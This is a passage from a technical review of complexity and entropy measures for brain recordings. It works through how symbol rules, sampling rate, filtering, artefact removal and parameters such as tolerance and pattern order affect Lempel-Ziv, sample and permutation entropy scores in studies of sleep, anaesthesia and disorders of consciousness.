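Using more levels keeps more of the signal. *Dynamical Complexity Of Short and Noisy Time Series* (2016) describes the usual method, which divides the range between the smallest and largest values into equal bins and gives each bin a symbol. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend several levels because two discard too much of the signal.

Bins of equal width are even more vulnerable to artefacts than a mean threshold. With two bins, the boundary lies halfway between the extremes. In the segment with the loose electrode, that boundary is above 80 µV, so only samples from the artefact become ones and the limit falls to 0.29 bits. Bins that each contain the same number of samples would avoid this, much as a median threshold does for two symbols.

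Using more symbols also requires more data. In a random string of N samples with α equally likely symbols, the average phrase is roughly log N/log α symbols long. At 2,500 samples this is about 11 symbols for a binary string, 6 for four levels and 3 for sixteen. Phrases this short allow few repeats, which makes it harder to tell a structured signal from a random one. Zozor, Mateos and Lamberti (2013), in *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches*, warn that when the string is short compared with the alphabet, the phrase count for nearly any signal that is not constant or periodic will probably be close to the number of samples.

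Extra levels may not help if they are in the wrong places. Zozor and colleagues illustrate the placement problem with the logistic map. At some settings, the map alternates between two values, both above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 turns the alternation into a constant string of ones. A threshold of 2/3 reveals the alternation but still hides the map's later changes to cycles of four or more values.

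They also compared symbol rules on a real recording, 180 seconds of scalp EEG from one electrode during a woman's epileptic seizure. They used 10-second windows of 1,024 samples and tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 equal-width levels. None of these versions of LZ detected any of the known phases of the seizure. A version based on the rank order of neighbouring samples changed at the start of the seizure, at the two transitions within it and at its end. But this was a single recording, its very large swings in amplitude are the worst case for equal-width bins, and they did not try a median threshold.

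### Rank-order symbols

Permutation LZ, the method that worked on the seizure, takes d neighbouring samples, ranks them by size and uses their order as the symbol. It then moves forward by one sample and repeats. There are d! possible symbols. With d = 2 they are up and down, as in the last row of the first table, and with d = 3 there are six, such as low-middle-high and low-high-middle. The LZ algorithm then counts new phrases in the string of symbols, so the result depends on their sequence, whereas permutation entropy in its basic form depends only on how often each symbol occurs.

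Ordinal patterns require no threshold, and a constant offset does not change them. A slow drift has little effect because it hardly changes the order of samples a few milliseconds apart. An isolated artefact alters only the few patterns that include its edges or peak.

Permutation LZ responds to different activity from binary LZ. An up-down string changes at every peak and trough, however small. Suppose a 1 Hz slow wave that reaches 50 µV has a 20 Hz ripple of 5 µV on top. The ripple is steeper than the wave, so the voltage reverses direction about 40 times a second but crosses zero only a few times. Rank patterns therefore mostly reflect the ripple, while a median threshold mostly picks up the slow wave.

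The same property makes rank patterns sensitive to faint noise. Zozor and colleagues suggest treating two samples as equal if they differ by less than a chosen amount, which reduces this sensitivity but adds another setting.

The number of possible symbols rises steeply with d, from 6 at d = 3 to 720 at d = 6. *Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness* (Mateos, Guevara Erra and colleagues, 2017) applied orders 3 to 6 to scalp, intracranial and MEG recordings from nine people. Values were highest in wakefulness and lowest in the deepest sleep, and they fell during seizures. The windows for the MEG seizure recordings contained 625 samples, fewer than the 720 possible symbols at order 6, so a high value at that order may partly reflect the shortage of data. The study did not include thresholded LZ for comparison, so it cannot show whether ranking improved the separation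 between states.

For recordings with several channels, Zozor and colleagues rank the channels against each other at each instant instead of ranking successive samples. The score does not depend on the order of the channels. It separated a simulated three-channel chaotic system from noise even when the channels were only weakly linked, whereas thresholding at 0.5 did so only when the links were strong.

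### Ordinary and permutation LZ in patients

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared a median threshold with rank patterns on the same clinical EEG in *EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness*. Their 25 patients had been in a disorder of consciousness for at least a month after a stroke (17) or a traumatic injury (8). Fourteen were in a minimally conscious state, with small but definite signs of awareness. Eleven were in an unresponsive wakefulness (vegetative) state, in which patients open their eyes but show no signs of awareness. Each diagnosis was based on the best of five assessments within a week on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard behavioural test. The study also included healthy controls.

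Liu and colleagues recorded from 62 electrodes while the patients were awake, kept frequencies between 1 and 45 Hz and reduced the sampling rate to 500 Hz. They removed eye and muscle artefacts and cut the data into overlapping 10-second segments, from which an expert selected 25 by eye. They used the median of each segment as the threshold for ordinary LZ and patterns of three successive samples for permutation LZ, then averaged each measure over all segments and electrodes.

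| | Ordinary LZ | Permutation LZ |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls, mean ± SD | 0.395 ± 0.037 | 0.913 ± 0.027 |
| Minimally conscious, mean ± SD | 0.269 ± 0.064 | 0.857 ± 0.036 |
| Unresponsive, mean ± SD | 0.212 ± 0.042 | 0.806 ± 0.039 |
| Controls against minimally conscious | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Minimally conscious against unresponsive | p = 0.355 | p = 0.001 |
| Correlation with behavioural score in patients | 0.24 (p = 0.252) | 0.54 (p = 0.005) |

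Both measures separated healthy people from patients, but only permutation LZ separated the two groups of patients. Its correlation with the behavioural score was strongest at the front (0.68) and back (0.61) of the head. Liu and colleagues used a regression model to choose among both measures from five regions, and frontal permutation LZ was the best classifier. They found no evidence that the cause of the injury or the time since the injury explained the result.

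The advantage is probably smaller than the p-values suggest. The means and standard deviations imply a Cohen's d between the patient groups of about 1.0 for ordinary LZ and 1.4 for permutation LZ. With groups of this size, a d of 1.0 would normally give a p-value near 0.02 before correction for multiple tests, so the reported 0.355 looks too high. The abstract, unlike the results section, reports that ordinary LZ distinguished the groups. For permutation LZ, the reported test statistic (U = 96) would give a p-value of about 0.3, not 0.001. If 96 is instead a rank sum, which MATLAB's function for this test returns, the p-value is about 0.01.

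The difference between the two correlations is also uncertain. With 25 patients, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.18 to 0.77 for permutation LZ and from −0.17 to 0.58 for ordinary LZ. Liu and colleagues did not report a test of the difference.

Their permutation values may also be on a different scale from the published formula, which multiplies the phrase count by the base-6 logarithm of the number of samples, then divides by the number of samples. White noise would score only about 0.6 on this scale, because successive patterns share two samples, so only three of the six patterns can follow any given one. The group means of 0.81 to 0.91 would make sense if the program used base-2 logarithms, which make every score about 2.6 times larger. The base does not affect the comparison between groups, but another hospital would need to know it before adopting a cut-off.

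Liu and colleagues suggest that permutation LZ did better because a threshold gives the same symbol to small, fast variations that rank patterns preserve. This explanation fits how the two rules work. At 500 Hz, a pattern of three samples spans only 4 milliseconds, so permutation LZ depends heavily on the fastest activity that the 45 Hz filter lets through. That activity can come from the brain or from muscle tension that remains after artefact removal.

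## Sampling rate, filters and artefact removal

All the methods described so far count samples rather than seconds, so the sampling rate sets their time scale. At 250 Hz, half the rate Liu and colleagues used, a pattern of three samples spans 8 milliseconds instead of 4. Filters and artefact removal then determine which activity remains at that scale.

### Faster sampling lowers the score per sample

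Brain voltages change smoothly, so samples taken closer together are more alike and each new one adds less information. Montoya and colleagues simulated a two-state Markov chain, in which each digit depends only on the one before it. This chain shows how large the effect can be. As in the previous section, its entropy rate is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), where q is the chance that the next digit differs from the current one. If the digits have a lag-1 autocorrelation of ρ, q is (1 − ρ)/2.

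Suppose ρ is 0.9 at 250 Hz. The digit then changes at 5% of steps, and the entropy rate is 0.29 bits per sample. If we keep only every second digit, two neighbours in the thinned string differ when exactly one of the two original steps was a change, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The correlation drops to 0.9² = 0.81, and the entropy rate rises to 0.45 bits per sample. Keeping every fourth digit gives a correlation of 0.9⁴. The table also includes the same process sampled at 1,000 Hz, and its last column estimates the raw phrase count from the formula for long strings.

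| Sampling rate | Correlation between successive digits | Bits per sample | Bits per second | Phrases in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 0.97 | 0.10 | 100 | 75 |
| 250 Hz | 0.90 | 0.29 | 72 | 63 |
| 125 Hz | 0.81 | 0.45 | 57 | 55 |
| 62.5 Hz | 0.66 | 0.66 | 41 | 45 |

The process is the same in every row. As the sampling rate drops from 1,000 Hz to 62.5 Hz, the information per sample rises more than sixfold, while the information per second falls by more than half. Faster sampling gives more bits per second because it records the time of each change more precisely. This process changes state about 13 times a second, and doubling the sampling rate adds roughly one bit for each change.

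The effect of the sampling rate therefore depends on the unit. When researchers reduce the rate, the raw count for a segment of fixed duration falls, but the score per sample, which is the count divided by N/log₂ N or by a shuffled count, rises. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* reports bits per character, which is also a measure per digit rather than per second. The lag-1 autocorrelation also depends on the sampling rate, since one lag is 0.5 milliseconds in one of Montoya and colleagues' EEG datasets and 2 milliseconds in the other.

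The correlations in the table are between digits, not voltages. Binarized EEG will give somewhat different values because it is not a true Markov chain.

Changing the sampling rate can also alter the contrast between two states, which may be greatest at an intermediate rate. Suppose successive digits have a correlation of 0.90 in waking and 0.95 under anaesthesia, both at 250 Hz. The entropy rates then differ by 0.12 bits per sample. The difference grows to 0.22 bits if we keep every fourth digit, but falls back to 0.12 if we keep every sixteenth, because even the digits from anaesthesia are then fairly independent of each other.

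*Effects of sampling parameter variation on the complexity analysis of EEG* (2002) tested sampling choices on rat EEG. Lower sampling rates distinguished the recordings better, whether the researchers held the duration or the number of samples constant. At a fixed rate, longer recordings gave more stable values. The advantage of slower sampling fits the first part of the Markov example, which also shows that this advantage can't continue indefinitely as the rate falls. The contrast may even reverse at long time scales in slow-wave sleep, where *Changes in EEG multiscale entropy and power‐law frequency scaling* found lower entropy at short scales but higher entropy at long ones.

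### Aliasing and the low-pass cut-off

A recording with f samples per second can represent only frequencies below f/2, the Nyquist frequency. Activity above this limit appears at a lower frequency, an error called aliasing. For example, keeping every fourth sample of a 250 Hz recording gives a rate of 62.5 Hz and a Nyquist frequency of 31.25 Hz. Any 50 Hz mains interference then appears as a 12.5 Hz wave, inside the alpha band. Muscle activity above the limit also shifts to lower frequencies and makes the slower signal look noisier.

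To prevent this, researchers apply a low-pass filter, which removes activity above a chosen cut-off frequency, before they reduce the sampling rate. The cut-off also affects LZ because it limits how quickly the voltage can change between samples. For noise with equal power at all frequencies up to a cut-off c, the correlation between successive samples is sin(x)/x, where x = 2πc/f and f is the sampling rate. The correlation therefore depends only on the ratio of the cut-off to the sampling rate, as these examples show. The last column applies the arcsine law and the Markov formula.

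| Low-pass cut-off | Sampling rate | Correlation between successive voltages | Upper limit on entropy rate (bits per digit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Hz | 250 Hz | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 45 Hz | 500 Hz | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 45 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 90 Hz | 500 Hz | 0.80 | 0.73 |

EEG has more power at low frequencies, so its correlations are higher than these, but they follow the same pattern. Readers therefore need both the cut-off and the sampling rate to interpret a score. Liu and colleagues, for instance, kept frequencies from 1 to 45 Hz at 500 samples per second. *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* (Höhn, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) used the same range at 250 samples per second. The two groups' scores would not be comparable even if both had used the same threshold and algorithm.

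The steepness of the filter also matters. A fifth-order Butterworth filter, a common design, with a cut-off at 55 Hz still lets through about half the amplitude of a 60 Hz wave in a single pass, so some mains interference would remain where the supply is 60 Hz. A small mains wave can add threshold crossings to a smooth signal and raise LZ, while a very large one makes the string repeat regularly and lowers LZ. A notch filter removes the interference along with any brain activity at the same frequency.

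### Why slow waves dominate the count

A high-pass filter reduces drift by removing activity below its cut-off, but it can also change which rhythm determines the symbols. In the previous section's example, if the filter removes the 1 Hz wave and leaves the 20 Hz ripple, the signal crosses the median 40 times a second instead of a few. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* warns that a mean or median threshold may bias LZ towards low-frequency components.

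A faster rhythm does not always have a higher LZ. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed LZ in 10-second windows of a sine wave whose frequency gradually rose. LZ increased between 0.1 and 1 Hz but showed no clear trend between 5 and 50 Hz. A regular wave is predictable whether it is fast or slow, and LZ depends more on how irregular the remaining activity is than on its speed.

Published frequency ranges vary widely. *Glutamatergic Neurons in the Preoptic Hypothalamus Promote Wakefulness* used a low-pass filter at 115 Hz but excluded 45–75 Hz. *Study of changes in brain dynamics during sleep cycles in dogs* computed LZ separately for 1–16 Hz and 17–50 Hz because earlier results had differed between low and high frequencies.

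### Opposite results from the same sleepers

Höhn and colleagues compared two frequency ranges in the same recordings. Twenty-eight healthy men aged 18 to 25 each spent three experimental nights in the laboratory. The researchers recorded from 11 scalp electrodes during sleep, rest and mental tasks, and cut the data into 4-second segments of 1,000 samples. They then kept either 1–45 Hz or 30–45 Hz, set a threshold at the median Hilbert amplitude and computed LZ for each channel.

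With the wide range, LZ fell steadily from waking through light sleep to deep sleep and rose again in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams. With the narrow range, LZ was slightly higher in every sleep stage than in waking. The effect of sleep stage was statistically significant in both ranges, but the test statistic was 858 in the wide range and 22 in the narrow one.

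The two frequency ranges also gave opposite results for the tasks. The volunteers rested with their eyes closed and open, responded to some tones while ignoring others, and memorised word pairs that they later recalled. In the wide range, LZ was higher during the tasks than at rest and highest during recall, whereas in the narrow range it was lowest during recall. Opening the eyes raised LZ in the wide range. Höhn and colleagues attribute this to a change in alpha activity, which their narrow range excludes.

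Höhn and colleagues conclude that narrowband LZ gave no particularly meaningful results and advise caution in using it. They cite González, Mateos and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Low frequency oscillations drive EEG's complexity changes during wakefulness and sleep* that slow activity causes most of the change in LZ. Another partial explanation is the filter itself. The amplitude of a signal confined to a 15 Hz band can fluctuate only at rates up to about 15 Hz, whatever the person is doing, so the narrow filter holds constant much of what LZ would otherwise detect.

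The strong result in the wide range is also somewhat circular. Sleep scorers identify deep sleep by its slow waves, and the wide range includes most of those waves. A measure that responds to slow waves should therefore separate deep sleep from other stages, even if it has no independent connection with consciousness. The slope of the power spectrum gave the same order of sleep stages in this range. The rise in REM sleep is more interesting because people in REM sleep are unresponsive but often dreaming.

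### Ketamine and the upper frequency limit

The upper frequency limit can determine whether an anaesthetic appears to lower complexity. In *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, Brito, Li and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from eight rats given ketamine and eight given propofol. The recordings came from screws implanted in the skull and were sampled at 1,000 Hz, so the analysis could include much faster activity than earlier human studies of ketamine anaesthesia, which had used upper limits of 55 Hz or lower and had conflicting results on whether LZ fell.

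They computed single-channel LZ in 10-second segments, using the mean Hilbert amplitude as the threshold and shuffled copies for normalisation. The table gives the significant differences from waking at the frontal and parietal electrodes. The second row covers the period around the return of the righting reflex, which lets a rat turn itself upright.

| State, compared with waking before the drug | 0.5–175 Hz | 0.5–55 Hz | 65–175 Hz |
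|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine anaesthesia | Lower at both | No significant difference | Lower at both |
| Emergence from ketamine | Higher at both | Higher at both | No significant difference |
| Propofol anaesthesia | Lower at both | Lower at parietal only | No significant difference |

Ketamine anaesthesia had no significant effect on LZ when the analysis covered only activity below 55 Hz, but LZ clearly dropped when it included activity up to 175 Hz. The upper limit made less difference for propofol, because the drop came mainly from activity below 55 Hz.

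Brito and colleagues also divided each score by the LZ of artificial copies that had the same power spectrum but were otherwise random. With this normalisation, ketamine anaesthesia lowered LZ in all three ranges, including 0.5–55 Hz. The increase during emergence disappeared, and LZ at the frontal electrode in the 0.5–55 Hz range decreased instead. So a study limited to activity up to 55 Hz can detect an effect of ketamine anaesthesia, but whether it does may depend on the normalisation.

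With only eight rats per drug, a non-significant result does not show that the drug had no effect in that range. The drug comparison is also weakened because, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, the rats received ketamine as a single injection but propofol as a continuous infusion. The two groups may therefore have differed in the course of anaesthesia as well as the drug.

### Propofol, one band at a time

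Schartner and colleagues repeated their propofol analysis after filtering the signals into the conventional frequency bands. Each row below gives the number of volunteers, out of seven, whose LZc differed between waking and unconsciousness with a Cohen's d above 0.8.

| Frequencies kept | Higher in waking | No large difference | Higher in unconsciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 1 Hz | 5 | 2 | 0 |
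| Delta (1–4 Hz) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Theta (4–8 Hz) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Alpha (8–13 Hz) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Beta (13–30 Hz) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gamma (30–70 Hz) | 6 | 1 | 0 |

These results count against the idea that LZc falls under propofol only because slow waves take up more of the signal. Removing everything below 1 Hz eliminated only one large effect, and most volunteers still showed a large drop when the analysis included only beta or only gamma. Theta was a clear exception, which the narrowness of the band can't fully explain, because delta is narrower and still separated the states in five people.

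Schartner and colleagues describe alpha and theta as weaker bands. This fits the other two measures in their study better than it fits LZc, which had as many large effects in alpha as in delta or beta. With seven volunteers, a difference of one person between bands means little.

The gamma result also contrasts with the other two studies. Höhn and colleagues found slightly higher LZ during sleep at 30–45 Hz, and Brito and colleagues found no significant effect of propofol in rats at 65–175 Hz. Both analysed one channel at a time, while LZc combines 25 channels and so also falls when the channels become more alike. Sleep may also affect gamma activity differently from propofol, and the rat study covered higher frequencies. Another possible explanation is muscle activity, which scalp electrodes record along with gamma activity from the brain.

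### Muscle activity

When a muscle contracts, many fibres fire at slightly different times, and their combined voltage looks like fast, irregular noise. Even a little of this noise can considerably raise the score of a smooth brain signal, as the previous section's calculation for white noise showed.

*Removal of muscular artifacts in EEG signals* describes muscle artefacts as high-frequency activity above 20 Hz, while *ICA-S3M* reports a wider range, from below 10 Hz to beyond 200 Hz, that overlaps with much of the EEG. Filtering alone therefore cannot separate muscle activity from the EEG. A 45 Hz low-pass cut-off reduces the contamination but leaves some of it in the beta and low gamma bands.

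Muscle tone usually drops when people fall asleep or undergo anaesthesia, so a drop in muscle noise alone could produce the expected fall in LZ. Rejecting large deflections by eye, as Schartner and colleagues did, would miss the noise from weak, steady muscle tension. Their gamma result is more vulnerable to this problem than their delta result.

Höhn and colleagues tested for muscle effects by recording from the chin. In the narrow range, the effects of sleep and tasks on EEG complexity remained largely unchanged after they statistically removed the association with chin-muscle complexity. However, chin electrodes do not measure the forehead and temple muscles that lie closer to many scalp electrodes. This control also does not rule out muscle effects in the wide-range task results. The volunteers had to say the missing words aloud during recall, so some of the high LZ could come from jaw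 and face movements.

Muscle activity is unlikely to explain why wide-range LZ rises from deep sleep to REM sleep, because muscles are most relaxed in REM sleep and less muscle noise should lower the score. Eye movements could still have influenced the result, since Höhn and colleagues corrected for them only in the waking recordings.

### Cutting, joining and unmixing

Rejecting contaminated segments can change the average across segments, even though the counts for the remaining segments stay the same. Höhn and colleagues discarded any 4-second segment in which artefacts covered more than 1% of its length (40 milliseconds). Their automatic criteria included jumps of more than 50 µV per millisecond, differences above 400 µV within 200 milliseconds, and activity below 0.5 µV for at least 100 milliseconds. The last criterion would detect a dead electrode before binarization hid it. An amplitude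 limit much lower than 400 µV might reject genuine slow waves and raise the average score for deep sleep.

Joining the pieces that remain after artefact removal, as Schartner and colleagues did, probably has little direct effect on the Lempel-Ziv phrase count. A join may interrupt a repeated pattern and add a phrase or two, which is negligible among the thousands in an LZc string but could matter more for a single channel with about 60. Schartner and colleagues filtered the data after joining them, so a sudden jump at a join could make the filter oscillate briefly and distort neighbouring samples. Filtering the continuous recording first avoids this problem, although large artefacts can then spread into clean data.

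*TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* more cautiously built its 10-second segments only from consecutive clean stretches. It also kept only LZc values between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so that unusual values would not skew the average. This trimming is reasonable for an average but would distort an effect size calculated from the remaining values. If scores follow a bell curve, the middle half has a standard deviation 38% as large as the full set, which would make Cohen's d about 2.6 times larger.

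Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids discarding whole stretches of data. It separates the electrode signals into components that are as statistically independent as possible. Researchers remove the components that look like muscle or eye activity and recombine the rest. *Removal of muscular artifacts in EEG signals* notes that some components usually still contain a mixture of brain and muscle activity. *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG* says there is no standard procedure for choosing which components to remove. In 6 of that study's 24 participants, the researchers could not find a component that clearly represented the spike artefact from tiny eye movements.

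Removing muscle noise should lower single-channel LZ. ICA may lower LZc in a second way, by making the channels share more of their activity. If researchers remove three components from an 11-channel recording, the cleaned channels are mixtures of only eight signals, so the combined count can fall even if each channel remains equally irregular. The effect should be smaller when they remove a few components from 256 channels. If waking recordings need more cleaning than anaesthetised ones, ICA could reduce a real difference between the states as well as a false one.

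The ICA studies cited here concern artefact removal in general, not its effect on LZ. A direct test would compute LZ on the same recordings before and after each cleaning step, report how much was removed in each state, and check whether the difference in LZ between states changed. Höhn and colleagues' control for chin-muscle activity comes closest, but it adjusts the results statistically and does not compare cleaning methods.

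## Sample, permutation and multiscale entropy in short recordings

Sampling rate, filters and artefact removal affect sample, permutation and multiscale entropy as well as LZ, but these entropy measures also have parameters of their own. All three estimate probabilities by counting events in the signal, and some of these counts are very small when the recording lasts only a few seconds.

### Sample entropy

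Sample entropy measures how unpredictable the next sample of a signal is, given the few samples before it. Researchers choose a template length m, usually 2, and a tolerance r. Two stretches of signal match if their corresponding samples differ by no more than r. B is the number of pairs of m-sample stretches that match, and A is the number of those pairs that still match when both stretches are extended by one sample. Sample entropy is −ln(A/B). It is zero if every pair still matches and rises as fewer do.

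In the ten voltages from the section on symbols (1, 5, 9, 7, 8, 3, −4, −6, −5 and −2 µV), three pairs of two-sample stretches match at a tolerance of 3 µV: (5, 9) with (7, 8), (9, 7) with (7, 8), and (−4, −6) with (−6, −5). Only the last pair still matches when the next sample is added to each stretch, because the added samples, −5 and −2, differ by exactly 3 µV. Sample entropy is therefore ln 3, or 1.10. At a tolerance of 2.5 µV, the same three pairs match but none still matches with the next sample added, so A is zero and sample entropy has no finite value.

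A short recording of white noise has a milder form of this problem. Suppose it has 100 normally distributed samples, and we set m = 2 and r to 0.2 standard deviations. Two randomly chosen samples then match with a probability of 0.112. Because the samples are independent, this probability is the same after earlier matches, so the true sample entropy is −ln 0.112, or 2.19. The recording has 98 two-sample stretches that are followed by another sample, and these form 4,753 pairs. About 60 of the pairs (4,753 × 0.112²) should match, and about 7 (4,753 × 0.112³) should still match when the next sample is included.

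The estimate thus depends on about seven matches. Three fewer would raise it from 2.15 to 2.71, and three more would lower it to 1.79. Because of the logarithm, missing matches change the estimate more than the same number of extra ones, so short recordings score too high on average. Increasing m to 3 would reduce the expected number of four-sample matches to less than one. Longer recordings quickly reduce the problem because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples. A recording of 1,000 samples would give about 700 three-sample matches.

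EEG yields more matches than white noise because neighbouring samples are similar. But these matches come in clusters. If two stretches match, the stretches starting one sample later probably match too, so the count overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### The tolerance

Researchers usually express r as a fraction of the signal's standard deviation, so that multiplying every voltage by the same factor does not change the result. *Multiscale entropy analysis of biological signals* (Costa, Goldberger and Peng, 2005) describes fractions of 0.1 to 0.2 as typical and uses 0.15, while 0.5 is common in EEG studies. The table shows how this choice affects the results for 100 samples of white noise with m = 2.

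| Tolerance (standard deviations) | Chance that two samples match | Expected two-sample matches | Expected three-sample matches | True sample entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.084 | 34 | 3 | 2.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.112 | 60 | 7 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.276 | 363 | 100 | 1.29 |

A wide tolerance r gives a more stable estimate, but it treats quite different voltages as equal. For a continuous signal, the true sample entropy also keeps rising as r shrinks, so it does not converge on an entropy rate in bits as LZ does. Sample entropy values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same r and the same template length m.

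Artefacts can widen the tolerance. In the earlier example of a loose electrode, half a second at 200 µV contaminated a 10-second signal with a standard deviation of 10 µV. The artefact raises the standard deviation to about 45 µV, so a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations grows from 2 to 9 µV. If the clean signal were white noise, its sample entropy would fall from 2.19 to about 0.75. The median threshold protects LZ from outliers, but sample entropy has no similar protection unless researchers replace the standard deviation with a more robust measure of spread.

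### Approximate entropy and self-matches

Sample entropy replaced an earlier measure, approximate entropy, which Steven Pincus developed for short and noisy biological data. For each stretch of m samples, approximate entropy finds the proportion of stretches of the same length that match it. It takes the logarithm of each proportion and averages the logarithms, then repeats the calculation for stretches of m + 1 samples and subtracts the second average from the first. *ECG Approximate Entropy in the Elderly during Cycling Exercise* explains that counting each stretch as a match for itself avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

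These self-matches make short signals look too regular. In the white-noise example with r = 0.2, each two-sample stretch matches about 1.2 others on average, and each three-sample stretch matches about 0.14 others. Including the self-match changes these averages to 2.2 and 1.14. The ratio between them drops from about 9 to about 2, and its natural logarithm drops from 2.2 to 0.7. (The exact value of approximate entropy differs somewhat, because it averages logarithms rather than counts.)

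Self-matches can also change which of two signals has the higher approximate entropy. *The Appropriate Use of Approximate Entropy and Sample Entropy with Short Data* (Yentes, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) describes how white noise can score below a periodic signal when the tolerance r is very small and above it when r is larger. If r is small enough, each stretch of noise matches only itself at both lengths, m and m + 1, and approximate entropy is zero.

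Sample entropy excludes self-matches and so avoids the bias they cause, but it sometimes has no finite value. It also does not always distinguish groups better than approximate entropy does. Yentes and colleagues cite research on body temperature in patients with multiple organ failure in which approximate entropy separated two groups better.

### How many samples are enough

Published minimums for sample entropy range from 80 samples to several hundred. *Aging and cardiovascular complexity* lists recommendations of 200 samples and of 10ᵐ to 20ᵐ, which is 100 to 400 for m = 2, as well as a brain-imaging study that distinguished young from old adults with 85. In its own heartbeat-interval data, 80 samples were enough to separate the two age groups, but with fewer the values diverged to infinity. This happens when no matching sequences still match after one more sample is added to each. Fifty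 samples of white noise, for example, would give fewer than two three-sample matches on average at r = 0.2. A recording long enough to separate two groups may still be too short for a clinical cut-off.

Yentes and colleagues tested approximate entropy and sample entropy on series of 200 samples. Some were artificial (a repeating series, a chaotic one and white noise), and others recorded the length, width and duration of steps by 26 young and 24 older adults on a treadmill. Both measures were extremely sensitive to the parameters, especially at 200 samples or fewer, though sample entropy was less so. Yentes and colleagues recommend using more than 200 samples, setting m = 2 and trying several values of r before choosing one. But a researcher who picks the r that best separates two groups will overstate the difference, so it would be safer to report the results for every r tried.

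Grandy, Garrett and colleagues (2016), in *On the estimation of brain signal entropy from sparse neuroimaging data*, give no fixed minimum number of samples, because the number needed depends on the size of the effect and the number of participants. They simulated 1,000 series each of white noise and 1/f noise, whose power falls as frequency rises, roughly as in EEG. They compared sample entropy at lengths from 32 to 32,768 samples with its value at 65,536 samples. Sample entropy was too high in short series, especially for 1/f noise.

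The likely cause is the tolerance, which is scaled to the standard deviation of the series. A short series of 1/f noise misses some of the slowest fluctuations, so its standard deviation is too small, the tolerance is too narrow and too few stretches match. When Grandy and colleagues used the standard deviation of the long series instead, the two kinds of noise had similar errors.

This could affect comparisons between states of consciousness. Deep sleep contains more slow activity than waking, so short segments may inflate sample entropy more in deep sleep and make the difference between the two states look smaller. Using segments of equal length would not remove this error, but setting r from the whole recording in each state might.

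### Permutation entropy

Permutation entropy is the Shannon entropy of the rank-order patterns used in permutation LZ. Besides the order d (the number of samples in each pattern), researchers choose a lag τ, the number of steps between those samples. With d = 3 and τ = 2, for example, a pattern compares samples 1, 3 and 5, and the next compares samples 2, 4 and 6. If pᵢ is the share of windows that show pattern i, the normalised permutation entropy is

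−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ d!

Normalized permutation entropy of order d is 1 if all d! patterns are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. It can reach 1 only if the recording has enough windows to include every pattern. At order 6 there are 720 patterns, but one second at 250 Hz contains only 245 windows of six successive samples. If every window had a different pattern, the entropy would be log₂ 245 / log₂ 720, or about 0.84, and this is the maximum. Some patterns will repeat by chance, so white noise would typically score about 0.80.

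| Order | Possible patterns | Highest possible value, 1 s at 250 Hz | White noise, 1 s | White noise, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The white-noise values in the table are approximate because the calculation treats overlapping windows as independent. By the same calculation, white noise would score about 0.90 at order 6 in the 625-sample windows that Mateos and colleagues used for MEG recordings of seizures. A normal MEG signal near that value might be close to the ceiling, which would hide differences between normal states. The drop during a seizure would still be visible, because seizure signals contain far fewer patterns.

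Short recordings lower permutation entropy but raise sample entropy and LZ. Suppose artefact rejection leaves 10 seconds of clean data from waking but 5 seconds from anaesthesia. Permutation entropy pooled over each state would then exaggerate the drop under anaesthesia, while sample entropy would understate it. Using the same number of windows in both states prevents most of this distortion. Lowering the order of permutation entropy also helps, although patterns of three samples capture little about longer sequences.

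### Ties

Rank order is ambiguous when two samples are equal. Exact ties almost never occur in a continuous voltage, but recording equipment creates them by rounding each voltage to the nearest available step. Suppose a signal has a standard deviation of 10 µV and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.99, and the equipment rounds to whole microvolts. Successive samples typically differ by 1.4 µV before rounding, so about 27% of neighbouring pairs become equal.

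A common rule in permutation entropy ranks the earlier of two equal samples as the lower one, which turns every tie into a rise. At order 2, rises then make up about 64% of the patterns instead of 50%, and permutation entropy drops from 1 to 0.95. A flat signal is treated as a steady rise and scores zero. Breaking ties at random makes rises and falls equally likely again, but the same flat signal then scores close to 1. Another option is to give ties their own symbol, although this increases the number of possible patterns.

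Ties also make permutation entropy depend on amplitude, which otherwise would not affect it. If the example signal had half the amplitude, ties would rise from 27% to 49% of neighbouring pairs. Faster sampling also increases ties, because successive voltages are closer together. Recording the original signal in steps of 0.1 µV would reduce ties to about 3%. Researchers should therefore report the recording resolution and the rule for ties, and should not round the data before ranking.

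### The lag and the sampling rate

The lag determines how much time a pattern covers. Mateos and colleagues used a lag of one sample for recordings made at 200 to 625 Hz. Patterns of order 6 therefore spanned 25 milliseconds at 200 Hz and 8 milliseconds at 625 Hz.

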